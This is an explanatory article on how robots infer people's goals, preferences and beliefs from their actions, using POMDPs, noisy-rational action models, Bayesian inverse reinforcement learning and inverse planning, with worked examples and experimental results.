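# Inferring a Person's Internal State from Behaviour with Sequential Decision Models

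## Hidden states, observed actions and decision processes

A driver on a highway needs to change lanes, and there is a car alongside. If the other driver is paying attention, they will probably slow down or speed up to leave room. If they are looking at a phone, they may carry on, and the lane change could end in a collision. The two cases can look identical from outside until the other driver reacts to something. A self-driving car faces the same difficulty, because its sensors do not measure whether the other driver is paying attention.

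Researchers in robotics and cognitive science have developed a family of methods for this problem that treat the hidden fact as an additional unknown in a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. The robot predicts how a person would act under each possible value of the unknown, watches what the person does, and shifts its estimate towards the values that fit that behaviour. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) start with a version of the lane change and call the unknown the person's internal state, φ.

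### What counts as an internal state

An internal state is anything in a person that affects their actions but is hidden from the robot. Goals are the simplest kind, since they often come from a short list. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, give the examples of the dish a cook has in mind and the folder a computer user is trying to reach. Preferences are a matter of degree, such as how much a driver cares about speed compared with distance from other cars. A robot's model usually represents preferences as numerical weights, and the possible combinations are endless. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes how her group dealt with this by sorting drivers into a few styles and estimating only the style.

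Attention is harder to classify. In the 2016 simulations, Sadigh and colleagues modelled a distracted driver by reducing the weight that an attentive driver gives to avoiding collisions. This treats attention as a preference, even though a driver on the phone wants to avoid a crash just as much. It is reasonable only to the extent that being distracted and caring less about collisions produce similar driving.

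The hidden state can also include what a person believes. The robot in *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (2025) shares a kitchen with a person and tracks what that person knows about the state of the cooking, because a cook who has not seen that the onion is already chopped may walk over to chop it. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a person supervises a robot and can step in, and the hidden variable is how much they trust the robot, which affects how likely they are to intervene. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) covers some models that represent a good deal of the user's mental state and one that reduces it to a single number for trust.

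Dragan reports that self-driving cars that treat people simply as moving obstacles become so cautious that they never manage to merge, or they sit at a four-way stop indefinitely. There is also some direct evidence that inference helps. In a 2016 online study by her group, 234 participants solved routing puzzles with a simulated robot. One version of the robot kept to its original plan, and another replanned each time the person reached a target. The second version finished significantly faster. A third version predicted which target the person was heading for and replanned before they got there, and it did better still. The game had a known list of targets and an objective that both sides shared, which are about the most favourable conditions for goal inference.

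### Markov decision processes

The mathematics starts with the case where nothing is hidden. A Markov decision process, or MDP, models an agent that acts, sees the result and acts again. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four things:

- a set of states, S
- a set of actions, A
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
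- a reward function R(s, a), the reward the agent can expect at once for taking action a in state s

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes golf as a Markov decision process (MDP). The state is the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot. The transition function gives difficult shots a higher probability of going astray, and the cost function assigns 1 to every stroke. Golf has the Markov property because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. For example, how the ball got into a bunker does not affect where it can go next.

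A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The agent wants the policy that earns the most reward over the long run, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Discounting by γ is equivalent to assuming that the process has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step.

To compare actions, the agent needs to know what each one is worth once the future is included. That is the Q-value, the total reward expected from taking an action now and acting well afterwards:

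Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′, and V(s′) is the highest Q-value in s′. Because Q and V depend on each other, a computer starts with V at zero everywhere, calculates every Q-value, takes the highest one in each state as the new V, and repeats until the values barely change. The best policy then picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

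In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used in their experiments, a step north, south, east or west has a reward of −1, and a diagonal step has a reward of −√2. Standing still also has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal. If the goal is three squares to the east with nothing in the way, and future rewards are not discounted, stepping east has a Q-value of −3. Standing still has a Q-value of −4 because it wastes a move, and stepping west has a Q-value of −5 because the agent must come back. An observer who sees someone step west therefore has reason to doubt that this was their goal. All the inference methods use such differences in Q-value between actions.

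### When part of the state is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent cannot see which state it is in. The agent receives an observation instead, so the model adds a set of possible observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation after a given action and resulting state.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the robot recognises it on arrival. The other three look alike. A move goes the intended way 90 percent of the time and the opposite way otherwise, and the robot stays put if it runs into the end of the row. At the start, it is equally likely to be in square one, two or four. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for those squares become 10, 45 and 45 percent. After it moves east again and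 still does not see the goal, they become about 10, 16 and 74 percent, so the robot is probably in square four, at the east end of the row.

The list of probabilities is the robot's estimate, b. Kaelbling and colleagues show that, if the robot computes b properly, no further detail about past actions and observations would improve its estimate of where it is. A policy for a POMDP can therefore map estimates to actions and ignore the rest of the history. The robot cannot safely replace b with its single best guess, because how unsure it is should affect what it does. For example, a lost robot may do well to stop and read a sign. The framework has no special category for actions that gather information. Every action both changes the world and reveals something to some degree, and an optimal policy weighs the two effects together.

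### The person inside the robot's decision process

In the corridor, the robot's own position was hidden. For a robot among people, Sadigh and colleagues define the full state as a pair, (x, φ). The robot sees the physical state x, which contains the position, speed and heading of both cars, but it does not see the other driver's internal state φ.

The robot's action u_R and the person's action u_H both change the physical state. This would normally make the problem a two-player game, with the difficulty of each player reasoning about the other. But if the robot has a model of the person's policy, it can substitute that policy into the equations of motion. The policy gives the action the person would take in situation x, after robot action u_R, if their internal state were φ. The other driver's response to the robot's steering then becomes part of the dynamics, and only φ remains unknown.

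| Part of the POMDP | In the lane change |
|---|---|
| State | (x, φ): the motion of both cars, and whether the other driver is attentive |
| Action | u_R: the robot car's steering and acceleration |
| Transition | Vehicle physics plus the other driver's response |
| Observation | x, and the other driver's action u_H |
| Observation function | The probability of each u_H, given x, u_R and φ |
| Reward | Progress towards the new lane without a collision |

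The observation row is the important one. Here the robot learns from what a person does, so its observation is whether the person brakes, rather than what a square looks like, as it was in the corridor.

Fern and colleagues also picture this construction as a set of separate MDPs, one for each possible value of φ, all with the same visible states. For the lane change there are two, one with an attentive driver and one with a distracted driver, on identical roads. The robot is in one of them but doesn't know which. If it knew, it would face an ordinary MDP.

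Most work on assistance treats the world as visible and the person's internal state as hidden. *NOPA* (2023), on helpers in the home, calls this a mixed-observability MDP and notes that researchers commonly assume a fully visible world. In *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), the robot's policy takes two inputs, the physical state x and the estimate b(φ) of the person's internal state.

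The problem can be hard in the worst case even when only the person's goal is hidden and the world is perfectly predictable. Fern and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, deciding whether any policy can reach a given reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it has no known efficient general solution. The person's unpredictability alone is enough to make the problem as hard as a general POMDP. The proof relies on a person whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, and Fern and colleagues regard such cases as unlike those an assistant would realistically meet.

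A second simplification, that φ stays constant, is more questionable. Sadigh and colleagues assume this for the whole interaction, and Fern and colleagues assume it for the length of one task. The assumption seems fine for a lane change that takes a few seconds. It fits trust poorly, because the robot's own behaviour can change how much a person trusts it. It also fits poorly in the 2025 kitchen study, where the robot chooses actions to update what the person knows, which changes what they do next.

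### An action model, an inference rule and a planner

To use these methods, a robot needs three separate components. The action model gives the probability of each human action, given the situation and the internal state. The inference rule uses an observed action to update the estimate b(φ). The planner chooses the robot's action, given x and that estimate.

The inference rule is nearly always Bayes' rule, which is rarely disputed. The substantive assumptions are in the action model. A designer can learn this model from recordings of people, as the 2018 study on human intentions did, or derive it from the assumption that people mostly choose actions with high Q-values but sometimes make mistakes (noisy rationality). Baker and colleagues argue for the second approach because it yields predictions in situations nobody has recorded.

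Whichever route the designer takes, the choice affects the estimate. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that how the robot updates its estimate depends on the entire policy it attributes to the person as well as on the action it saw. Dragan gives the example of a gymnastics coach who simplifies and exaggerates a movement for a pupil. A robot that took the demonstration for a competition performance would draw the wrong conclusion about the coach's aim, even though its Bayesian arithmetic would be correct.

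Planners face a different problem, because POMDPs of this kind are computationally hard to solve. In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues wrote that nobody could solve them tractably except in one case, which worked because its states and actions were discrete. Robots of the time therefore planned with their current estimate, observed the result and replanned at the next step. This is passive estimation, in which the robot learns from whatever the person happens to do. It is fast, but the robot does not act to gain information, as a car does when it edges towards the next lane to see how the other driver reacts. The review *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) reports that exact solutions are still too complex for humanoid robots, which often combine a quick Bayesian estimate of the person's intent with a controller that replans over a short horizon.

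### The robot's estimate and the person's beliefs

The technical literature calls b(φ) the robot's "belief", which can be confusing because φ can include the person's own beliefs. The robot's belief is a probability distribution over the person's possible internal states, while the person's beliefs are what they take to be true of the world or the robot. For example, a kitchen robot might assign a probability of 80 percent to the cook thinking that the onion is still whole, where the cook's thought is part of φ and the probability is part of b(φ).

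Dragan's notation separates the two, and her examples show why this is useful. People make the same kind of inference in the other direction when they work out a robot's goal from its movements. In a 2013 experiment, a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles curved out wide towards the correct one, which helped participants work out its goal sooner. This path was less efficient, but the robot took it to influence the participants' beliefs. The group later extended this from goals to driving style, with an autonomous car that shows people how aggressively it drives.

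Many models leave out the person's beliefs. In 2009, Baker and colleagues assumed that the figures in their mazes could see everything, so belief always matched reality and only the goal had to be inferred.

### Where the approach came from

The earliest precursor is plan recognition, in which Schank and Abelson (1977) and Kautz and Allen (1986) used logic to connect observed actions with the goals they would serve. Charniak and Goldman (1991) added probabilities, but someone still had to supply the probability of each action under each goal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addressed the related problem of recovering an MDP's reward function from observed optimal behaviour. Cognitive scientists used the same kind of inference to explain how people understand one another. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005)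 described inferring someone's goal as inverting a model of rational action, and by 2009 Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum were calling this inverse planning and testing it against people's judgments. In all of this work, the observer only watches. The 2007 conference version of *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues) considered a machine that also has to act, using an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden state was the user's goal and whose actions were offers of help.

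## Estimating goals and preferences from actions

The usual action model is noisy rationality, which converts Q-values into probabilities:

P(u_H | x, φ) = exp(β Q_φ(x, u_H)) / Σ exp(β Q_φ(x, u))

Here x is the situation and u_H is the action the person takes. Q_φ(x, u_H) is the Q-value of that action for a person with internal state φ. The sum runs over every action u the person could take, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Papers often leave the sum out and write P(u_H | x, φ) ∝ exp(β Q_φ(x, u_H)), where ∝ means "proportional to". If the person can react to the robot, x must also include the robot's action u_R.

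The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly the person favours better actions. In the earlier maze example, the Q-values were −3 for stepping east, −4 for standing still and −5 for stepping west. If these were the only possible actions, a person with β = 1 would step east 67 percent of the time, stand still 24 percent and step west 9 percent. With β = 2, they would step east 87 percent of the time and west only 2 percent. With β = 0, all three actions would be equally likely. As β grows, the person comes closer to always taking the best action.

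Only differences between Q-values affect the choice probabilities. If one action's Q-value is 1 higher than another's, that action is e^β times as likely to be chosen, or about 2.7 times when β = 1. A noisily rational person therefore makes mistakes, but mistakes become exponentially less likely as the loss in Q-value grows. A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged.

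### Why the exponential form

Many formulas would make better actions more likely. One argument for the exponential uses the principle of maximum entropy, which E. T. Jaynes set out in 1957. Suppose the observer knows the average Q-value of a person's actions but nothing else about how the person chooses. Many sets of probabilities have that average. The principle is to choose the most evenly spread of them, because any other choice would add an assumption for which there is no evidence.

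To find those probabilities, the observer maximises the entropy, −Σ P log P, while holding the average Q-value at its known level and the total probability at 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives log P = βQ + constant, which is the exponential form. Here β is the multiplier that keeps the average Q-value at its known level. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used the same principle to choose among the many distributions over drivers' routes that fitted the data equally well. The argument is about what an observer should assume, so it is not evidence that people choose this way.

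Researchers who study choices between products or means of transport reach the same formula by assuming that people make no mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, gives the example of choosing how to travel. The traveller weighs cost, time, reliability and safety, and takes the best option. An analyst who has data only on cost and time treats everything else as a random addition to the value of each option. If these additions are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability that an option is best has exactly the exponential form. β is higher when the random additions are smaller.

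A low β can therefore mean that the person is careless, or that the observer is missing much of what matters to them. The difference matters once a robot watches someone for more than one step. Careless slips may well be independent, but an unseen consideration can push every step the same way. For example, a person may keep to the left because the floor on the right is wet. A robot that treats each of those steps as independent evidence about their goal will become too confident.

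### Updating the estimate

Once the person has acted, Bayes' rule gives the robot's new estimate:

b′(φ) = b(φ) P(u_H | x, φ) / Σ b(φ′) P(u_H | x, φ′)

The calculation has four steps:

1. For each possible φ, work out the Q-value of every action the person could have taken.
2. Convert these Q-values into the probability of the action they did take.
3. Multiply that probability by the current estimate, b(φ).
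4. Divide each result by the total, so that the new estimates add up to 1.

The new estimate is then the starting point for the next observation.

A person stands between two cups, A on the left and B on the right. A step towards the cup they want is worth 1 more than a step away from it. With β = 1, they step left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, if they want A, and 0.27 if they want B. If the robot initially gives each cup a probability of 0.50, one step left raises its probability that the person wants A to 0.73. Each further step left multiplies the odds on A by e^β, so after three steps left the odds are e^(3β) to 1.

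| Steps to the left | Estimate for cup A, β = 0.2 | Estimate for cup A, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

The same three steps are stronger evidence the more rational the robot assumes the person to be. With β = 0.2, the robot would need 15 steps to reach a probability of 0.95. So if the designer sets β to 1 but the person's behaviour is closer to 0.2, the robot will assign a probability of 0.95 after three steps when it should assign 0.65.

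The result also depends on the starting estimate. If the robot knew that this person picks cup B nine times out of ten, three steps to the left with β = 1 would raise the estimate for A to only 0.69. The order of the steps makes no difference, since a step right cancels a step left whenever it comes. Ignoring the order is sensible if the person has wanted the same cup throughout, but less so if they might have changed their mind, because the latest steps should then count for more.

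### How people infer goals in mazes

Baker and colleagues tested in 2009 whether people's own judgments about goals follow this kind of calculation. Their participants watched a dot move through a simple maze and were told that it was an intelligent alien. The researchers compared the participants' judgments with three models of inverse planning, all of which used noisy rationality and Bayes' rule but assumed different kinds of goal:

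- a fixed goal, which the alien pursues until it gets there
- a switching goal, which can change after any step with some small probability
- a goal with subgoals, where the alien may first visit another place on the way

They also included a simple rule of thumb, which is to guess from the latest movement alone that the alien wants whatever it has just moved towards. Mathematically, this is the switching model with a goal that can change freely at every step.

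In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 animations of an alien moving on a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The grid had three marked goals, A, B and C, and a wall that was either solid or had a gap. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings depended partly on routes the alien had not taken. When it went around a wall that had a gap, people thought B less likely than when the wall was solid, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

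In the second experiment, another 16 people saw whole paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier, marked point. There were 95 of these judgments. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths to a single visible goal, then judged whether the same alien, starting from somewhere new, would go straight to the goal or take an indirect route through a possible subgoal. The table gives each model's correlation with the average human judgment, using cross-validation to avoid rewarding a model for having more parameters.

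| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Switching goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the switching model in the first experiment because most paths pointed to one goal throughout. Their predictions differed mainly where the alien had gone around the wall or through the gap and its latest steps fitted both A and B. In one such case, people who had seen the alien go around the wall rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The rule of thumb, which doesn't use the earlier part of the path, made them about equally likely.

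In the second experiment, the fixed-goal and subgoal models scored low partly because they have to give the same answer at every point on a given path, whereas people's answers varied along it. In the third experiment, the switching model could explain a detour only as an arbitrary change of mind, so it gave no basis for predicting the same detour next time. People did expect the detour again, especially after seeing the alien pass through the same spot from several starting points.

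No single model was best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues checked how well each one explained the aliens' paths, without using the human ratings. In every experiment, the model that best explained the paths also best matched people's judgments. They suggest that people infer the kind of goal as well as the particular goal. The best-fitting β also varied, from 0.5 for the switching model in the second experiment to 5 for the subgoal model in the third. The paths in the third experiment were less erratic, and participants in the second had heard that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go. Whatever the reason, a designer cannot assume that a value of β from one task holds in another.

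These high correlations show that people judge simple animated figures roughly as an inverse planner would. They do not measure whether the judgments would be correct for real people, because the researchers made the paths themselves and there was no real person whose goal could be checked against the judgments.

The switching model is still useful to a robot and is easy to add to the two-cup calculation. Before each update, the robot mixes its current estimate with its starting one to allow for a possible change of mind. With β = 1 and a weight of 0.25 on the starting estimate, the probability of A after three steps left is 0.90, compared with 0.95 without switching. If the person then takes two steps right, the probability of A falls to 0.33, making B more likely. Without switching, it would still be 0.73 after the same five steps.

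### From a list of goals to a range of preferences

With two cups or three goals, the robot can do the calculation separately for each possibility. It cannot do this for preferences, such as how much someone dislikes left turns, because the weight on a preference can take infinitely many values. Inverse reinforcement learning faces the same problem because it infers a whole reward function from behaviour.

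Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed in 2007 to keep a probability distribution over all possible reward functions. They used the same exponential action model, with the letter α for β, and described the parameter as the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well. The update has the same form as before, with a reward function R in place of φ:

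P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(u_1 | x_1, R) × P(u_2 | x_2, R) × …

A distribution over possible rewards is more useful than a single estimate because different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose an action leads at random to one of three states, and a person keeps choosing it. A high reward at any of the three would explain the choice equally well.

The designer puts what they already know about the rewards into the starting distribution P(R). If most states probably have no reward, a distribution with a sharp peak at zero makes sense. If the task is to reach a goal, a better choice is one that favours low rewards in most states and high rewards in a few. For adventure games, in which similar situations tend to have similar values, Ramachandran and Amir used a starting distribution that links the rewards of neighbouring states, and it gave more accurate results than treating every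 state separately. They also proved that the original method of Ng and Russell (2000) is a special case of theirs. That method returns the single most probable reward function under the sharply peaked distribution, provided that the person behaves perfectly and the observer knows their whole policy.

Since nobody can calculate this distribution exactly, Ramachandran and Amir sample from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts with a random reward function and repeatedly considers a small change to it. If the change makes the reward function more probable, given the person's actions and the starting distribution, the algorithm accepts it. If the change makes it less probable, the algorithm sometimes accepts it anyway, but less often the larger the drop. In the long run, the algorithm visits each reward function in proportion to its probability. To save time, it keeps track of the best policy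 for the current reward function. Because a small change to the reward function usually alters that policy little or not at all, the algorithm rarely has to plan from scratch.

A robot that has a distribution of reward functions, but must choose one policy and stick to it, should choose the policy that is best for the average reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this policy has the smallest expected loss. Their result does not carry over to a robot that will keep learning about the person while it acts, because such a robot can do better by choosing actions that let it adjust to what it learns later.

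Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using behaviour from simulated agents rather than people. One kind of agent had not quite finished learning its task, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. For both kinds, the method recovered the rewards more accurately and produced better policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm did.

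### Scoring whole routes

Ziebart and colleagues did use human behaviour, from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The drivers covered more than 100,000 miles, and the road network had over 300,000 segments. Estimating a separate reward for each segment would have been hopeless, so the researchers described every route with 22 numbers, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They then looked for one set of weights, θ, that explained the drivers' choices. Their model scores a complete route by its total reward:

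P(route | θ) ∝ exp(θ · f(route))

Here f(route) is the list of 22 numbers. There is no separate β, since larger weights have the same effect.

Scoring whole routes is different from scoring each action by its Q-value. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. At the start, the driver chooses between route 3 and a road that later divides into routes 1 and 2. Both choices have the same Q-value, so a model that scores actions gives each a probability of 50 percent. Route 3 then gets 50 percent, and routes 1 and 2 get 25 percent each. A model that scores whole routes gives each route a probability of one third, because all three are equally good.

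Whether a model scores actions or whole routes can change what an observer concludes. Scoring actions makes routes with few junctions look more probable than they should, and the best route may not be the most probable one. Scoring whole routes can give too much weight to routes that are nearly the same. If route 3 divided briefly into two almost identical streets, the model would count it as two routes and raise its combined share from a third to a half. Which approach is more realistic probably depends on whether people choose a route as a whole or decide at each junction.

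To learn the weights, the algorithm compares the drivers' actual totals with the totals predicted by the current weights. If the drivers used motorways more than predicted, it raises the weight on motorway miles, and it continues adjusting until the totals match. On a predictable road network, the algorithm can't get stuck on weights that are only locally best.

The researchers trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the remaining 7,403. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the one the driver took. A model that scored single actions reached 77.3 percent, and choosing the fastest route reached 72.4 percent. The 1.5-point advantage of scoring whole routes over single actions is small but statistically significant. Scoring whole routes had a larger effect on probabilities, making the drivers' actual routes about 2.9 times as probable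 on average as scoring single actions did, assuming natural logarithms. That effect matters more for inferring goals, because Bayes' rule uses the probability of what the person did.

Once the model has the weights, it can also estimate where a driver is going. For each destination, it adds up exp(θ · f) over every way of continuing there from the current position, and divides this by the same sum from the start of the trip. The ratio is low for any destination that the driver could have reached more directly by another road. The model then multiplies the ratio by how common the destination is to get the estimate. In one example with five possible destinations, a driver's route west almost ruled out the three in the east. The two in the west fitted the route about equally well, so their estimates depended mostly on how often drivers went to each.

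Actions on roads have predictable results, since turning left takes the driver left. But where results can be random, the 2008 method relied on an approximation that works only if the randomness has little effect on behaviour. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009) developed the method further for such settings. In 2010, Ziebart and other colleagues introduced a different version, maximum causal entropy, in which a person's choices can depend on what has happened so far but not on how later chance events turn out.

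### Planning for every hypothesis

All of these methods have to solve a planning problem for each hypothesis, which takes almost no time in a small maze. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects, so a robot that first has to find the best plan for each of twenty possible goals may never get to interpret an action.

A particle filter reduces some of this computation. The robot keeps a limited number of concrete guesses about φ, called particles, each with a weight. When the person acts, the robot raises the weights of guesses that made the action likely and lowers the others. Occasionally, it drops guesses with very low weights and copies those with high weights. The weighted guesses approximate b(φ), and the robot only has to work out what its current guesses imply. However, it may drop the correct guess too early.

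Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, combined a particle filter with a different model of the person. In their model, people don't know the best plan, so they search for one until they run out of patience, follow the partial plan they have found, and search again when it ends or something unexpected happens. The amount of searching varies at random, and the search is noisy, so people sometimes follow up a poor idea. Because they carry out their plans faithfully, their mistakes come from planning, whereas noisy rationality places mistakes in the choice of individual actions.

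This reduces the computation needed for inference, because the observer can plan piecemeal too. Each particle contains a goal and a partial plan that the person may be following. The algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, extends the plan only when it doesn't cover the person's next step. The algorithm can also bring back goals it has dropped if the person later moves close to them, which helps it avoid losing the right one.

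The planning model also interprets some mistakes differently from noisy rationality. In one test environment, an agent must collect keys and open doors to reach one of three gems. Suppose it picks up one key, sets off, and then turns back for a second key it needs for the blue gem. Under noisy rationality, turning back is just another error, and errors that undo earlier steps are fairly likely. An observer using that model still favoured the yellow gem after the agent turned back. Under the planning model, the agent had not looked far enough ahead the first time, and turning back is good evidence for the blue gem. An agent can also use up its only key on the wrong door and lose any chance of the gem it wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method can still recognise that goal, unlike earlier methods that assume goals are always achievable.

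They compared their algorithm with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in four environments. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path, and the average computing time per step. The last column is for a version that was given the whole path in advance to decide which states to plan for, which would be impossible in real use.

| Environment | Goals | States | Inverse plan search | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | Same, with the path known in advance |
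|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | about 10⁵ | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

In the three larger environments, the new algorithm was far faster and more accurate than the version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that a robot could run. That version did no better than chance in two of them, mostly because its planner could not get through enough states to find good policies. In the small taxi environment, where planning is easy, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes noisy rationality, was both faster and more accurate than the new algorithm by this point in the path. When given the path in advance, it was more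 accurate in all four environments. The results are therefore strong evidence for planning piecemeal in large environments, but weaker evidence for the new model of human error. The new algorithm also had an advantage because the suboptimal paths in the comparison were generated by the planning model it assumes.

Two pilot studies tested the algorithm with people. In the first, five volunteers produced 30 paths each, and the algorithm ranked their true goal first 79 percent of the time with the keys and gems and 73 percent with the blocks. In the second, eight people judged an agent's goal in ten paths, six of which involved mistakes or failure. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with the new algorithm's and at 0.51 with those of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The groups were very small, but the difference between the correlations is large and in the expected direction.

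The algorithm needs a finite list of goals, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it only in environments where actions have predictable results. It also assumes that the agent can see the whole maze and that the agent fails only because it didn't plan far enough ahead. Someone who didn't know that a second door was locked might pick up one key and have to come back for another, taking exactly the same path as someone who knew but didn't plan far enough ahead.

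## Estimating what a person believes

Someone who wants milk and thinks it is in the fridge will look there, even if it is on the table. A robot that estimates only their goal has to treat this as a slip or conclude that they want something else from the fridge. Both interpretations are wrong, because the person is acting sensibly on a false belief. To interpret their actions, the robot must estimate their beliefs as well as their goal.

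Suppose a mug is in cupboard 1 and plates are in cupboard 2, and everyone knows where the plates are. A robot initially assigns a probability of 0.7 to a person wanting the mug and 0.3 to their wanting a plate. People have a 0.9 probability of going to the cupboard where they believe the item they want is, and a 0.1 probability of going to the other one. The person walks to cupboard 2.

If the robot assumes that the person also knows where the mug is, someone who wants the mug would go to cupboard 2 only by mistake. Bayes' rule then gives:

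P(wants the mug) = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.21

If the robot allows a 0.2 chance that the person thinks the mug is in cupboard 2, someone who wants the mug would go there with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The estimated probability that the person wants the mug then becomes 0.40. If the chance of that false belief is 0.9, the estimate hardly moves from 0.7, because the person would probably go to cupboard 2 whichever item they wanted.

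| Chance they think the mug is in cupboard 2 | Estimate that they want the mug, after they walk to 2 | After they look in 2 and leave for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

The last column continues the example. The person opens cupboard 2, sees only plates, and goes to cupboard 1 without taking one. The probability of doing this is 0.1 for someone who wanted a plate and 0.9 for someone who wanted the mug, since they now know it must be in cupboard 1. If the robot assumes the person knew where the mug was all along, the two moves cancel out and its estimate returns to 0.70. If it allows for a false belief, it can interpret the moves as a search, which is good evidence that the person wants the mug.

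The walk to cupboard 2 is also evidence about what the person believes. In the middle row, the probability that they think the mug is there rises from 0.20 to 0.40. If the robot then learns that they want the mug, this probability should rise to 0.69. If it learns that they want a plate, the probability should return to 0.20, because a person fetching a plate would go to cupboard 2 wherever they thought the mug was. The robot therefore needs a joint estimate, with a probability for each combination of goal and belief.

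### The person as a planner with partial information

With more than two cupboards, the robot also needs a model of how people form and change their beliefs. One approach is to model the person as solving their own POMDP. The hidden part of the robot's POMDP is the person's internal state, φ, while the hidden part of the person's is the world, such as what is behind a cupboard door. The person's beliefs are a probability distribution over possible worlds, written as m because b is the robot's estimate. φ then consists of the person's goal, g, and their beliefs, m. The goal usually stays the same during a task, but m can change every time the person looks at something.

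Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, proposed a framework for inferring beliefs and desires together. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, developed a model with three parts:

- Perception: the person sees everything in their line of sight, in all directions.
- Inference: they combine what they see with what they already believed, using Bayes' rule.
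- Planning: they choose actions that should get them what they want at low cost, given their beliefs. Noisy rationality allows for mistakes.

For a single action, the observer's calculation is:

P(m₀, m₁, g, o, x | u_H) ∝ P(u_H | m₁, g) × P(m₁ | o, m₀) × P(o | x) × P(m₀, g, x)

Here x is the state of the world, o is what the person sees, and m₀ and m₁ are their beliefs before and after seeing it. The first three terms on the right-hand side are, in order, the planning, inference and perception parts of the model. The last term is the observer's starting estimate, which includes x because the observer may not know the state of the world either.

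The formula estimates a person's beliefs by combining evidence about what they could see with evidence from their actions. If the person had a clear view into an open cupboard, the observer can infer, before the person acts, that they know what is in it. If the observer doesn't know what the person saw, it can infer their beliefs from what they do.

The model also explains why people go and look at things, for example by walking to a window they can't climb through. Planning in a POMDP already accounts for what an action reveals, so Baker and colleagues did not need to add curiosity as a separate goal.

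Estimating beliefs takes much more computation than estimating goals alone, because the observer has to solve a POMDP for each combination of desires and starting beliefs. The 2017 study used small worlds, coarse grids of possible desires and beliefs, and approximate solvers. It also left out any beliefs the person might have about the observer, which matter when the observer is a robot in the same room.

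### The food truck experiments

In the first of two experiments, Baker and colleagues showed people animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to a campus that has only two parking spots. In one animation, the student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck nearby. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one.

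Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. A method that limits his possible goals to the trucks present cannot produce this conclusion, because the Mexican truck was not on campus that day.

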